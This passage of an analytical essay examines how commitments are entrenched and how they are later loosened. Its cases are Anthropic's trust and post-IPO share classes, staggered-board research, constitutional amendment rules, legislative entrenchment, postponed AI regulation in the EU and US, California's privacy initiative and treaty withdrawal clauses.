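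The case for a loose threshold early on is weaker than it looks in the table, because trustees can agree to a repair themselves. Stockholders need the failsafe only when trustees refuse a sensible change, such as one that reduces the trustees' own power. If trustees would accept three quarters of the repairs, the chance that a tight threshold blocks a needed one falls from 20% to 5%, and a loose early threshold then has no advantage. The strongest reason to start with a loose threshold is doubt about the trustees, who were taking on a role that nobody had held before.

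Another drawback of a scheduled increase is that opponents know in advance when their last easy opportunity will be. An investor who disliked the trust had good reason to act before November 2025. The trust survived that date, but the temptation to change it depends more on rivals and money than on the date. The charter could instead have required 85% whenever a model had crossed a danger threshold or the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Somebody would have had to decide whether the condition had been met, and the company would have wanted a say in that decision.

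The higher threshold had applied for about a year when Anthropic went public with a new set of share classes.

### What the prospectus put in its place

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The new structure has five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) uses the October prospectus to explain most of them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

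| Class | Main holders | Votes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | No special provision |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | When Class F ends |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
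| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No expiry date |

Classes F and T consist of one share each and carry no right to profits. The Class F share elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose and decides most other shareholder votes. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute the Class F share's voting power.

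Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it. If only three were left, two would be enough. When the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would leave the decision to the other shareholders.

The trust's majority is four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. If filling that seat required anyone else's agreement, the trust would choose only three directors by itself, and those three would need a fourth vote for a majority.

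Even with a secure majority, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trustees would have to find directors willing to do it, or replace the ones they had. The prospectus also denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

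The way out still exists in a new form. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The old rule required both founders and investors to agree, unless 85% of all votes favoured the change. The employees with the most votes have promised to give the most stock away, so they may care less about the share price than investors do, but they also work for the founders.

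This could matter in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when employees reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right and the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders and employees could change the trust's powers without anyone having to resign. That protects the company against a terrible mistake by the trustees, but not against one by the founders and employees.

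The prospectus also allows for the Class T share to be transferred or cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as Reuters reported in The Standard (2026). If the share went to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but the new holder could elect directors who gave that purpose little weight.

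After the Class F share ends, the board will be divided into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, and shareholders will vote on one group each year. On a board of seven, a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to win a majority. No buyer could win a majority while the trust elects most of the directors, so staggering would help most if the trust had already lost its power.

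### The critics' case

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected early on that outsiders could not tell whether the trust had any real power. Anthropic had said that stockholders could overrule it, but outsiders didn't know how many votes this took. The charter supplied the thresholds but did not show who held the votes, which matters because a threshold of 85% is no obstacle if a few like-minded investors hold 90%.

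ailabwatch also complained that the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, remained unpublished. The stockholders' right to enforce the trust was in that agreement, and ailabwatch worried that they could use it to subvert the trust. A right of this kind can also be useful, because trustees who ignored their purpose might otherwise answer to nobody. Whether it was a safeguard or a loophole depended on wording that outsiders could not read.

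The charter itself was somewhat reassuring. ailabwatch found no major problem in it and thought its protective clauses were consistent with a real attempt to make the trust independent. One clause required the company to give the trust only five days' notice before transferring shares with at least half of the votes. ailabwatch would have preferred a threshold of 2% of the votes, though it said it did not know how much inconvenience this would cause.

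The trust was slow to use its power. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023 but announced its choice, Jay Kreps, only in May 2024. It could elect three of the five directors from November 2024, yet it did not appoint Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings until May 2025 (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, followed in April 2026.

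The delay left the trust easier to weaken, because while Kreps was the trust's only director, the rest of a full board could have reached the 75% needed for an amendment without him. The stockholders' thresholds were also lower during this period. Still, a careful search takes time, and rushing the appointment could have been worse.

The trustees have changed quickly. By October 2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from the original five, and one seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining, but he is not among the four trustees Lichtenberg lists. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. One-year terms make it easy for trustees to replace a weak colleague, but they also mean that people with a few months'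 experience may have to judge founders who have run the company since 2021.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The fourth trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank, and Shah runs a health charity. The trustees' job is to pick directors, not to test models, and people who have led large institutions may be good at it. But trustees also have to notice when the directors have become too lenient, which is difficult for anyone who cannot judge the technical evidence.

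Founders have several other ways to influence the board. Because the trust elects a majority of directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is one of the seven founders and the chief executive's sister.

Anthropic's defence is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder has also promised to give away 80% of their stake. Based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a founder who kept the promise would be left with about $4 billion. That considerably reduces the financial temptation,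 but it doesn't make the founders disinterested, as trustees are required to be.

The founders' votes also protect the trust. Public shareholders who wanted faster releases could not win a general vote without the founders, however many shares they bought. But this protection depends on people the trust may one day need to restrain.

### Pressure that votes do not stop

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure makes this statement of intent easier to honor because investors can't replace him for doing so.

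But suppliers can put pressure on the company without holding any votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion was due within twelve months. Amodei said that the listing put the company in a stronger financial position, and for the first year this looks right. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion from the offering, together roughly three times the payments due in that year. It could therefore afford a pause of some months. A pause of several years would be much harder, whoever elected the board, because the company would have to keep paying its suppliers without income from new models.

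### Do entrenched boards do worse?

Researchers have long studied companies whose leaders are hard to remove. They mostly measure whether shareholders do well, which is only part of what matters for an AI developer, but they disagree about the same trade-off between commitment and correction.

Dual-class stock gives some shareholders, usually founders, more votes than their financial stake would justify. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg reports these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who also looked at how technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards did in their first three years on the market. Those with dual-class stock came out roughly 19 percentage points ahead of similar stocks, and those with a single class ended up 2.4 points behind.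 The extra votes may not have caused the difference, since founders can demand them more easily when investors are eager to buy. Three years of returns also can't show what happens when a founder stays too long.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), a legal and economic argument rather than a statistical study, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel focus on the later years of a founder's control. They accept that a talented founder's control may benefit everyone at first. But they argue that the founder's advantage tends to fade as the business changes, and that founders who sell shares while keeping their votes bear less and less of the loss from their own mistakes.

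Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders won't voluntarily give up control once it stops benefiting the company. Suppose founders own 10% of a company, and ending their control would raise its value by $10 billion, of which they would gain $1 billion. If control is worth $2 billion to them personally, they will keep it, even though the total gain from ending it would exceed their loss. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that dual-class structures expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the controller vote to extend them.

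Anthropic's Class F share will eventually end, but it has no fixed end date and could last for decades if three founders stayed. The founders own about 9% of the company, counting all the shares it may have to issue, and would own about 2% after giving 80% away. Bebchuk and Kastiel would see such a small stake combined with majority control as a warning sign, because the founders would lose little if the share price fell. For a safety commitment, a small stake is partly the aim, because founders with less to gain from a release have less reason to hurry it. But they also have less financial reason to correct a mistake, so much more depends on their judgment and character.

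The evidence on staggered boards is more directly contested. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), Bebchuk and Alma Cohen examined American public companies from 1995 to 2002 and found that those with staggered boards had an economically meaningful amount less market value relative to their assets. The association was stronger when the staggered board was in the corporate charter, which shareholders cannot amend alone, than when it was in the bylaws, which they can. This suggests that some of the harm came from shareholders being unable to reverse the arrangement. Bebchuk and Cohen also offered what they called suggestive evidence that staggered boards reduced value and were not just more common in weak companies.

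By contrast, Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe found no evidence in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017) that adopting a staggered board lowered a company's value. Adoption was associated with higher value among companies that innovated a lot or relied heavily on relationships with employees, customers or suppliers. The study covered a much longer period, 1978 to 2015, and followed companies as they adopted or abandoned staggered boards. This matters because a company whose value is already low may adopt one to protect itself from a takeover, which would make staggered boards look harmful even if they had no effect.

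Their explanation is that a protected board can keep promises. A supplier may build a specialised factory, or an employee may learn skills that are useless elsewhere, if they trust that new owners won't soon change the terms. Following the same company over time controls for its permanent traits, but companies don't change their boards at random. A company that expects a long and promising research project may adopt a staggered board for that reason, and its value may then rise because of the project.

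Anthropic resembles the companies that seemed to benefit from staggered boards, since it does a great deal of research and has partners with large, specialised investments. But its board is due to become staggered only when most of the founders have gone, so the arrangement will protect directors whom nobody has yet chosen. Shareholders will then know much less than they do today about whose judgment they are protecting.

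## Constitutions and statutes: rules about changing rules

The 85% vote in Anthropic's old charter was a private version of the special amendment rules that constitutions have contained for centuries. Constitution writers mainly use four kinds, and many countries combine them.

| Method | Example | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Germany | Two thirds of the members of the lower house and two thirds of the votes in the upper house |
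| Delay across an election | Norway | A proposal soon after one general election and a two-thirds vote after the next |
| Ratification by other bodies | United States | Usually two thirds of both houses of Congress, then three quarters of the states |
| Unamendable clause | Germany | A new constitution |

A supermajority requirement protects a rule against a narrow majority, but a party with enough seats can still change the rule quickly. A required delay gives voters time to react. In Norway, politicians must wait until after the next election to vote on a constitutional amendment, as The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) explains, so voters can first remove the people who proposed it. Requiring ratification gives people with other interests a say. In the United States, any thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment, and the thirteen least populous have less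 than 5% of the population.

Germany's unamendable clause, Article 79(3) of its Basic Law, is a response to the failure of a supermajority requirement. In March 1933 Hitler obtained the two-thirds vote that the Weimar constitution required for the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without parliament, after his men had arrested or intimidated many of his opponents. Article 79(3) therefore bars any majority from removing certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

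Someone still has to interpret these principles. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed an amendment that replaced court review of some secret surveillance with review by a body that parliament appoints. Three of the eight judges thought this violated Article 79(3). The Basic Law also allows the German people to replace it by freely adopting a new constitution.

### Can one legislature bind the next?

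Most AI safety rules will be ordinary statutes, which a legislature can usually repeal by the same kind of vote that passed them. Under American and British constitutional doctrine, a legislature cannot make repeal harder for its successors. If an earlier and a later statute conflict, the later one applies.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that American law should drop this doctrine. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A later majority might try to repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban. The legislature can prevent this by making the two-thirds requirement apply to its own repeal as well.

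Evasion is harder to stop. The later majority could rename the park a recreational area or order the police to ignore cyclists. Posner and Vermeule reply that people try to evade every kind of law, including tax law and constitutions, and that officials respond by looking at what a measure does. That may be harder with an AI safety law. A legislature could leave a testing requirement intact but halve the budget of the agency that runs the tests, and it might have a legitimate reason to save money.

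Their case for entrenchment rests partly on the benefits of commitment described earlier. For example, lenders may charge a government less interest if a future majority cannot easily repudiate the debt. They add that a legislature that cannot entrench its laws may choose a worse way to bind its successors. If it wants to show foreign rivals that it will keep a strong army, it could pass a military budget that later legislatures could cut only by a two-thirds vote, or it could station troops abroad, where withdrawing them would be politically difficult. A legislature that cannot entrench the budget may send the troops, even though later majorities might prefer the budget.

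The traditional argument for the doctrine is that each legislature has equal authority. Posner and Vermeule answer that legislatures would also be equal if each could bind the next. They point out that nobody objects to a sunset clause, which ends a statute on a fixed date, even though it also settles something in advance for a later legislature. They also do not think later legislatures would run out of things to decide, because new technologies keep creating issues that earlier legislatures could not have settled.

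They take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes. If courts did not, the next majority would break the law by ignoring the two-thirds requirement, but it might suffer only damage to its reputation.

Several scholars replied, including Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. The main objection is that a simple majority could bind a larger one. If repeal required two thirds, 51 members of a 100-member chamber could pass a law that 66 could not repeal. A party that expected to lose the next election would have the strongest reason to use the power to entrench laws, and could protect its whole programme this way in its last month. Requiring the same supermajority to pass a law as to repeal it would prevent a simple majority from doing this. A safety law that needed two thirds for both would be more likely to have support from several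 parties, but less likely to pass at all.

Legislatures have found ways around such rules. A British act of 2011 required two thirds of the House of Commons to agree to most early elections. When the government couldn't get that vote in 2019, Parliament called an election by passing a new act, which needed only a simple majority. The United States Senate requires a two-thirds vote to end debate on a change to its own rules, but simple majorities reinterpreted the rules on confirming nominees in 2013 and 2017.

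### Who has the right to bind whom?

Thomas Jefferson objected to binding later generations at all, arguing in a 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to estimate that most adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. He didn't think the power to repeal a law was enough, because a corrupt assembly or a well-organised interest could block repeal.

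Madison replied in February 1790. He warned that if laws expired on a fixed date, most property rights would expire with them, leading to "the most violent struggles" between those who wanted to revive the old rules and those who wanted new ones. He also argued that one generation can fairly leave debts to the next if it also leaves the benefits, as with the cost of winning independence.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes developed Madison's side of the argument in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), arguing that constitutional rules can enable people to act, much as rules of grammar enable them to speak. A majority cannot decide anything without rules about who votes and how to count the votes. A parliament that had to settle those questions every year would have little time for anything else. By settling them once, the founders give later generations more power to govern themselves.

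A law that requires developers to report serious incidents fits this description well, because it gives later legislatures information they need to make their own choices. A permanent ban on a type of model fits less well because it makes the choice for them, so it has to be justified on other grounds.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron objects to comparing constitutional limits with a person's self-control. Someone who gives a friend his car keys before drinking knows what he wants and expects to be tempted. Citizens who disagree about rights have thought about the question and reached different answers, and some will later change their minds for good reasons rather than from weakness. If the side that wins today puts its answer beyond the reach of ordinary voting, its opponents can't change it by ordinary vote even if they later persuade a majority, and judges who also disagree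 will decide what it means.

This objection has some force for AI. People who accept the same evidence still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research, so a later majority that chose differently might not be giving in to temptation. The objection is weaker when the later decision-maker stands to profit, as a company does when it decides whether its own model is safe to sell.

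In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Karnofsky used the same image for Anthropic's pause pledge. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew much of his earlier view and argued that constitutions mostly bind other people. He cited the historian Jens Arup Seip, who thought that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster also doubted that founders are calmer than later generations, since countries tend to write constitutions during or after a crisis.

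On Elster's later view, the people who write an entrenched rule cannot justify it simply by saying that a society has bound itself, so they have to explain why those it restrains should accept it. This does not mean that binding others is wrong. Laws against pollution, for example, bind factories that did not ask for them.

Jefferson's principle can also support restraint. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a generation that allows publication makes a choice its successors cannot undo.

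### How long constitutions last

Jefferson's 19 years is close to the typical lifespan of a constitution. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) uses a dataset of national constitutions since 1789 and finds that only half last more than 19 years. Under its definition, a constitution's life ends when the country replaces it, but not when the country amends it through the constitution's own procedure.

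According to The Local, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years. If the risk of a constitution ending were the same every year, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean a risk of about 3.6% a year, and about 23 of the 900 would last 100 years. The actual number is lower partly because many constitutions still in force are less than 100 years old.

In their working paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins and colleagues treat ambitious leaders as a main threat to constitutions, and find that wars and other crises also destabilise them. Designers cannot prevent a war, but the conclusion of their book names three features that can help a constitution last: flexibility, specificity and the inclusion of many groups. In their data, constitutions that are easier to amend last longer, but only up to a point. People who need a change may have to replace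 a constitution that is very hard to amend, while one that is very easy to amend gives little protection against whoever is in power.

Ginsburg and Melton use the example of Norway, arguing that its 1814 constitution has lasted so long in large part because it is flexible. That flexibility also allowed Norway to correct a serious wrong in the original text, which barred Jews from the country until it was amended in 1851.

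The link between flexibility and survival may arise partly because a country whose parties can agree on amendments is probably stable for other reasons. Flexibility is also difficult to measure. When Ginsburg and Melton later analysed 790 constitutions, they found that formal amendment rules did not significantly predict how often countries amended their constitutions. A country's habits of amendment seemed to matter more.

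A long-lived document may keep few of its original rules, which is a further difficulty for AI safety. Norway's constitution survived by changing. A safety law that lasts fifty years but loses its testing requirement in its third year has not preserved the original commitment. The research therefore supports flexible rules for amending institutions and procedures more than for amending the protection they exist to provide.

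### Entrenchment without a special vote

A statute can be very hard to repeal even when a simple majority is enough to repeal it. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a supermajority rule, from functional entrenchment, in which politicians strengthen a policy's supporters or weaken its opponents. Politicians can do this by changing who votes, through suffrage or immigration rules, or by moving decisions to courts, agencies or international bodies. Levinson and Sachs ask why the law condemns formal entrenchment but mostly ignores functional entrenchment, which can have similar effects.

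Franklin Roosevelt used functional entrenchment to protect American old-age pensions. He insisted on funding them from workers' own contributions so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions and no later politician could abolish them. Creating an agency to carry out a law can also help entrench it. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) discusses the American legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's theory that successful social movements produce "superstatutes", which become entrenched partly through the agencies that carry them out.

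In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set fares and routes. Airlines reorganised their networks, new competitors arrived, and soon hardly anyone had both a reason and the means to restore the old system. The tax reform of 1986, which removed many exemptions in return for lower rates, was less durable. It left the congressional tax committees in place and created no strong group that would lose if exemptions returned, and many later returned.

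AI legislation could create such groups. A House draft of June 2026 would make the largest developers hire licensed independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). After a few years, the audit firms would have staff and income to protect, and developers that had paid for audits might want new competitors to pay as well. But the audit firms would have the same reason to defend a useless test as a good one.

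A lack of regulation can also become entrenched. Each year without a rule, more companies build products that would break it, and more employees and investors would lose money if it came into force. Supporters of regulation therefore have less time to act than the formal voting rules alone would suggest.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act changed before it had built up much support of this kind. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but in EU law this often only begins a transition period. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators can enforce a duty only from its later date of application. The duties for most "high-risk" systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk uses as those that could seriously harm people, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who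 gets a loan.

Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards which tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the duties. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", but also mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies. The standards were indeed missing, but that does not show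 how much the lobbying mattered. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay for the opposite reason, because she thinks that the duties are excessive and that the EU postponed them without fixing them.

Like the delay Kydland and Prescott proposed for economic rules, the AI Act's two-year wait gave people time to prepare, but it also gave opponents two years to reopen the law. No one had yet been refused a job by a system that broke the new duties, and few companies had investments in compliance to protect.

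The new dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that they do not depend on when the standards appear, and advises companies not to plan on another extension. But companies have already seen the deadlines postponed once. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing in good time costs €1 million, while waiting costs €1.5 million if the deadline holds and nothing if it moves again. Waiting is then cheaper on average if the chance of another postponement is above one third. If many companies wait, they will be unprepared in late 2027, and the legislature will have a reason to postpone the duties again. The houses in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example put the same kind of pressure on the government.

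Some of the delay's effect is permanent, because a system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new copies. The delay gives developers of recruitment software and similar systems another 16 months to qualify.

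Other parts of the law became stricter. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes new bans on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and stronger investigative powers for the European AI Office. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI, were not postponed. They had applied since August 2025, whereas the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect when they were postponed. One case cannot show that taking effect early protected the general-purpose duties, but a legislature that wants a safety duty to last has reason to bring at least part of it into effect early.

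### The fight over state AI laws

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States have also tried to set binding rules. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed that states lose federal funding if they enforced AI regulations over the next ten years, according to Butler (2025), *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Alan Butler runs EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill failed.

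The proposal would not have bound Congress, which could have repealed it at any time. But repeal would normally have needed both houses, 60 senators to end debate and the president's signature. Congress had passed no general AI law, so in practice the proposal would have restrained the legislatures that were acting and left the decision to Congress, which rarely acted. This closely fits Elster's later view of binding.

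Supporters of preemption have a reasonable concern about cost. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argues that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A single national standard would address this concern. A ten-year ban on state rules with no national standard would give companies certainty, but it would leave much of the danger unregulated and stop states from finding out which rules work.

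Later proposals have been shorter and narrower. The House draft of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. The freeze and the new federal audits would both have expired unless Congress renewed them. This sunset clause limits the harm from a drafting error, though the audits could lapse just as they became most useful. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to even a three-year freeze, and Keith quotes him as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

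The White House has also tried to restrain states without a statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that existing federal law overrides some of those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports both moves and EPIC's view that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

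Pressure may still have had an effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which it had already postponed once, with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing at the time, and no court had ruled yet. The state's politicians had been arguing about the act since they passed it, so they might have rewritten it anyway. The act's main requirements, like Europe's high-risk duties, changed before they applied.

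By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a statute preempting state AI laws. Democrats had won both houses in November, and Trahan was rewriting the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need many Republican votes to override him, because an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when every member votes.

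Under Trahan's approach, which she calls "floor preemption", states could go above the federal standard but not below it. A federal standard that is too weak would do less damage than under the earlier drafts, where a federal mistake could have blocked better state rules. A floor that is too strict would still bind every state.

### California's one-way privacy law

California voters adopted a one-way rule in 2020. In 2018, the state legislature had passed a privacy law to persuade a campaigner, Alastair Mactaggart, to withdraw a stricter ballot initiative. Companies then lobbied to weaken that law, and Mactaggart proposed a new initiative, which about 56% of voters approved.

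Under California's constitution, the legislature cannot amend an initiative without another public vote unless the initiative allows it. The state's privacy initiative lets a simple majority of both houses amend it, with the governor's signature, but only in ways that are consistent with its purpose and further it. Legislators can therefore strengthen privacy protections through ordinary legislation, but must go back to the voters to weaken them.

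The initiative also created a privacy agency with a guaranteed minimum budget, which protects it from a legislature that keeps the law but stops funding its enforcement. The agency had to write rules on automated decisions. Its final rules cover decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and businesses must comply from January 2027. People will have the right to be notified, to learn how the system reached its decision and, with exceptions, to opt out.

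The one-way rule protects the initiative's text much better than it protects the agency's rules. An early draft of those rules covered software that helped a person make a decision. After businesses and politicians objected, the agency limited the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, and it could do this without any amendment by the legislature.

A one-way rule also needs a clear direction. More privacy is fairly easy to recognise, but suppose the legislature wanted AI companies to keep users' conversations longer so that investigators could trace a planned attack. This might make the public safer but would reduce privacy, so a court could hold that the change needed a public vote. "More protective" may be just as hard to apply in Trahan's bill if a state replaces one safety test with another.

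California's voters can bind only their own state. Congress could displace the initiative without their approval by passing a privacy law that overrides state rules.

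## Treaties: exit, expiry and reassurance between rivals

Congress can override California because both belong to one legal system. Nobody has that power over rival states, so they have to agree to their own limits. Most treaties let members leave, usually by giving notice and waiting a few months. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) stresses that leaving a treaty differs from breaking it. A state that withdraws acts lawfully and in public, and it still answers for any violation it committed while it was a member. Its notice also warns the other members, who would get no warning from a state that stayed in and cheated.

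### Why states agree to exit clauses

An exit clause weakens a treaty because every member knows that the others may leave. But it also makes governments more willing to commit, since a government that could never leave would be slow to join or would insist on terms mild enough to accept in any circumstances.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) makes a similar argument for escape clauses in trade agreements, which let a government temporarily suspend a concession without leaving the agreement. A government that cuts tariffs does not know which of its industries will later face a surge in imports and demand protection. An escape clause lets it occasionally give in to these demands and then resume the concession. As in Lohmann's model of central banks, using the clause has to carry a penalty.

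An invented example shows why the size of the penalty for using an escape clause matters. Suppose a state gains 3 from membership in nine years out of ten, but loses 40 by obeying the rules in the tenth. It would lose 1.3 a year on average, so it stays out. If it can escape the rules in the bad year for a penalty of 10, it gains 1.7 a year on average and joins. The penalty can't be too low, because if the state could gain 5 by breaking a rule in an ordinary year, it would accept any penalty below 5 every year. If the penalty is above 27, the state is better off not joining. Between 5 and 27, the state can also promise more, since the penalty limits how much it can lose in a bad year.

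Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) examines whether governments choose treaty terms deliberately, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most of the agreements allowed withdrawal. States were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were unsure how its benefits would turn out. About half of the agreements had a procedure for settling disputes, mainly where members would be tempted to cheat or might later no longer want to keep their commitments. This suggests that governments think about these clauses, though it doesn't show that the clauses work.

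States rarely use the exits they negotiate. Helfer counted just over 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 among some 5,400 multilateral treaties. A count with narrower criteria for treaties and exits found 572 withdrawals by 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. Withdrawals may be rare because treaties bind their members, or because states mostly join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. States also sometimes withdraw as a bargaining move. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to press them to change, and later rejoined both.

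### A trial period, then permanence

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent. Italy and West Germany objected, because they did not yet know whether their neighbours would join, how much inspections would hamper their nuclear industries or how long their allies would protect them.

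Koremenos's article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) explains the compromise over the duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for states to learn before committing. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not offer them the option to let it lapse. By 1995 more than 170 states had joined and had seen how the treaty worked, and they extended it indefinitely without a vote.

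In the delegation model, waiting to make a rule permanent is worthwhile only if those who wait can still do so later. The NPT dealt with this by scheduling the decision and ruling out the worst option in advance. But permanence suited the nuclear powers better than the other members. Until 1995, the other members could threaten the nuclear powers with a short extension if they did not disarm. They gave up this leverage in return for further promises, including efforts towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, a zone that does not yet exist.

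A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it alone decides whether they justify leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it had only that one day of notice left to give, and left. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

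The other members have never settled whether North Korea left lawfully. A stricter reading of the notice period would not have helped them much, because North Korea had already produced plutonium while it was a member, and the withdrawal clause let it end its obligations and keep the plutonium.

### When the threat changes

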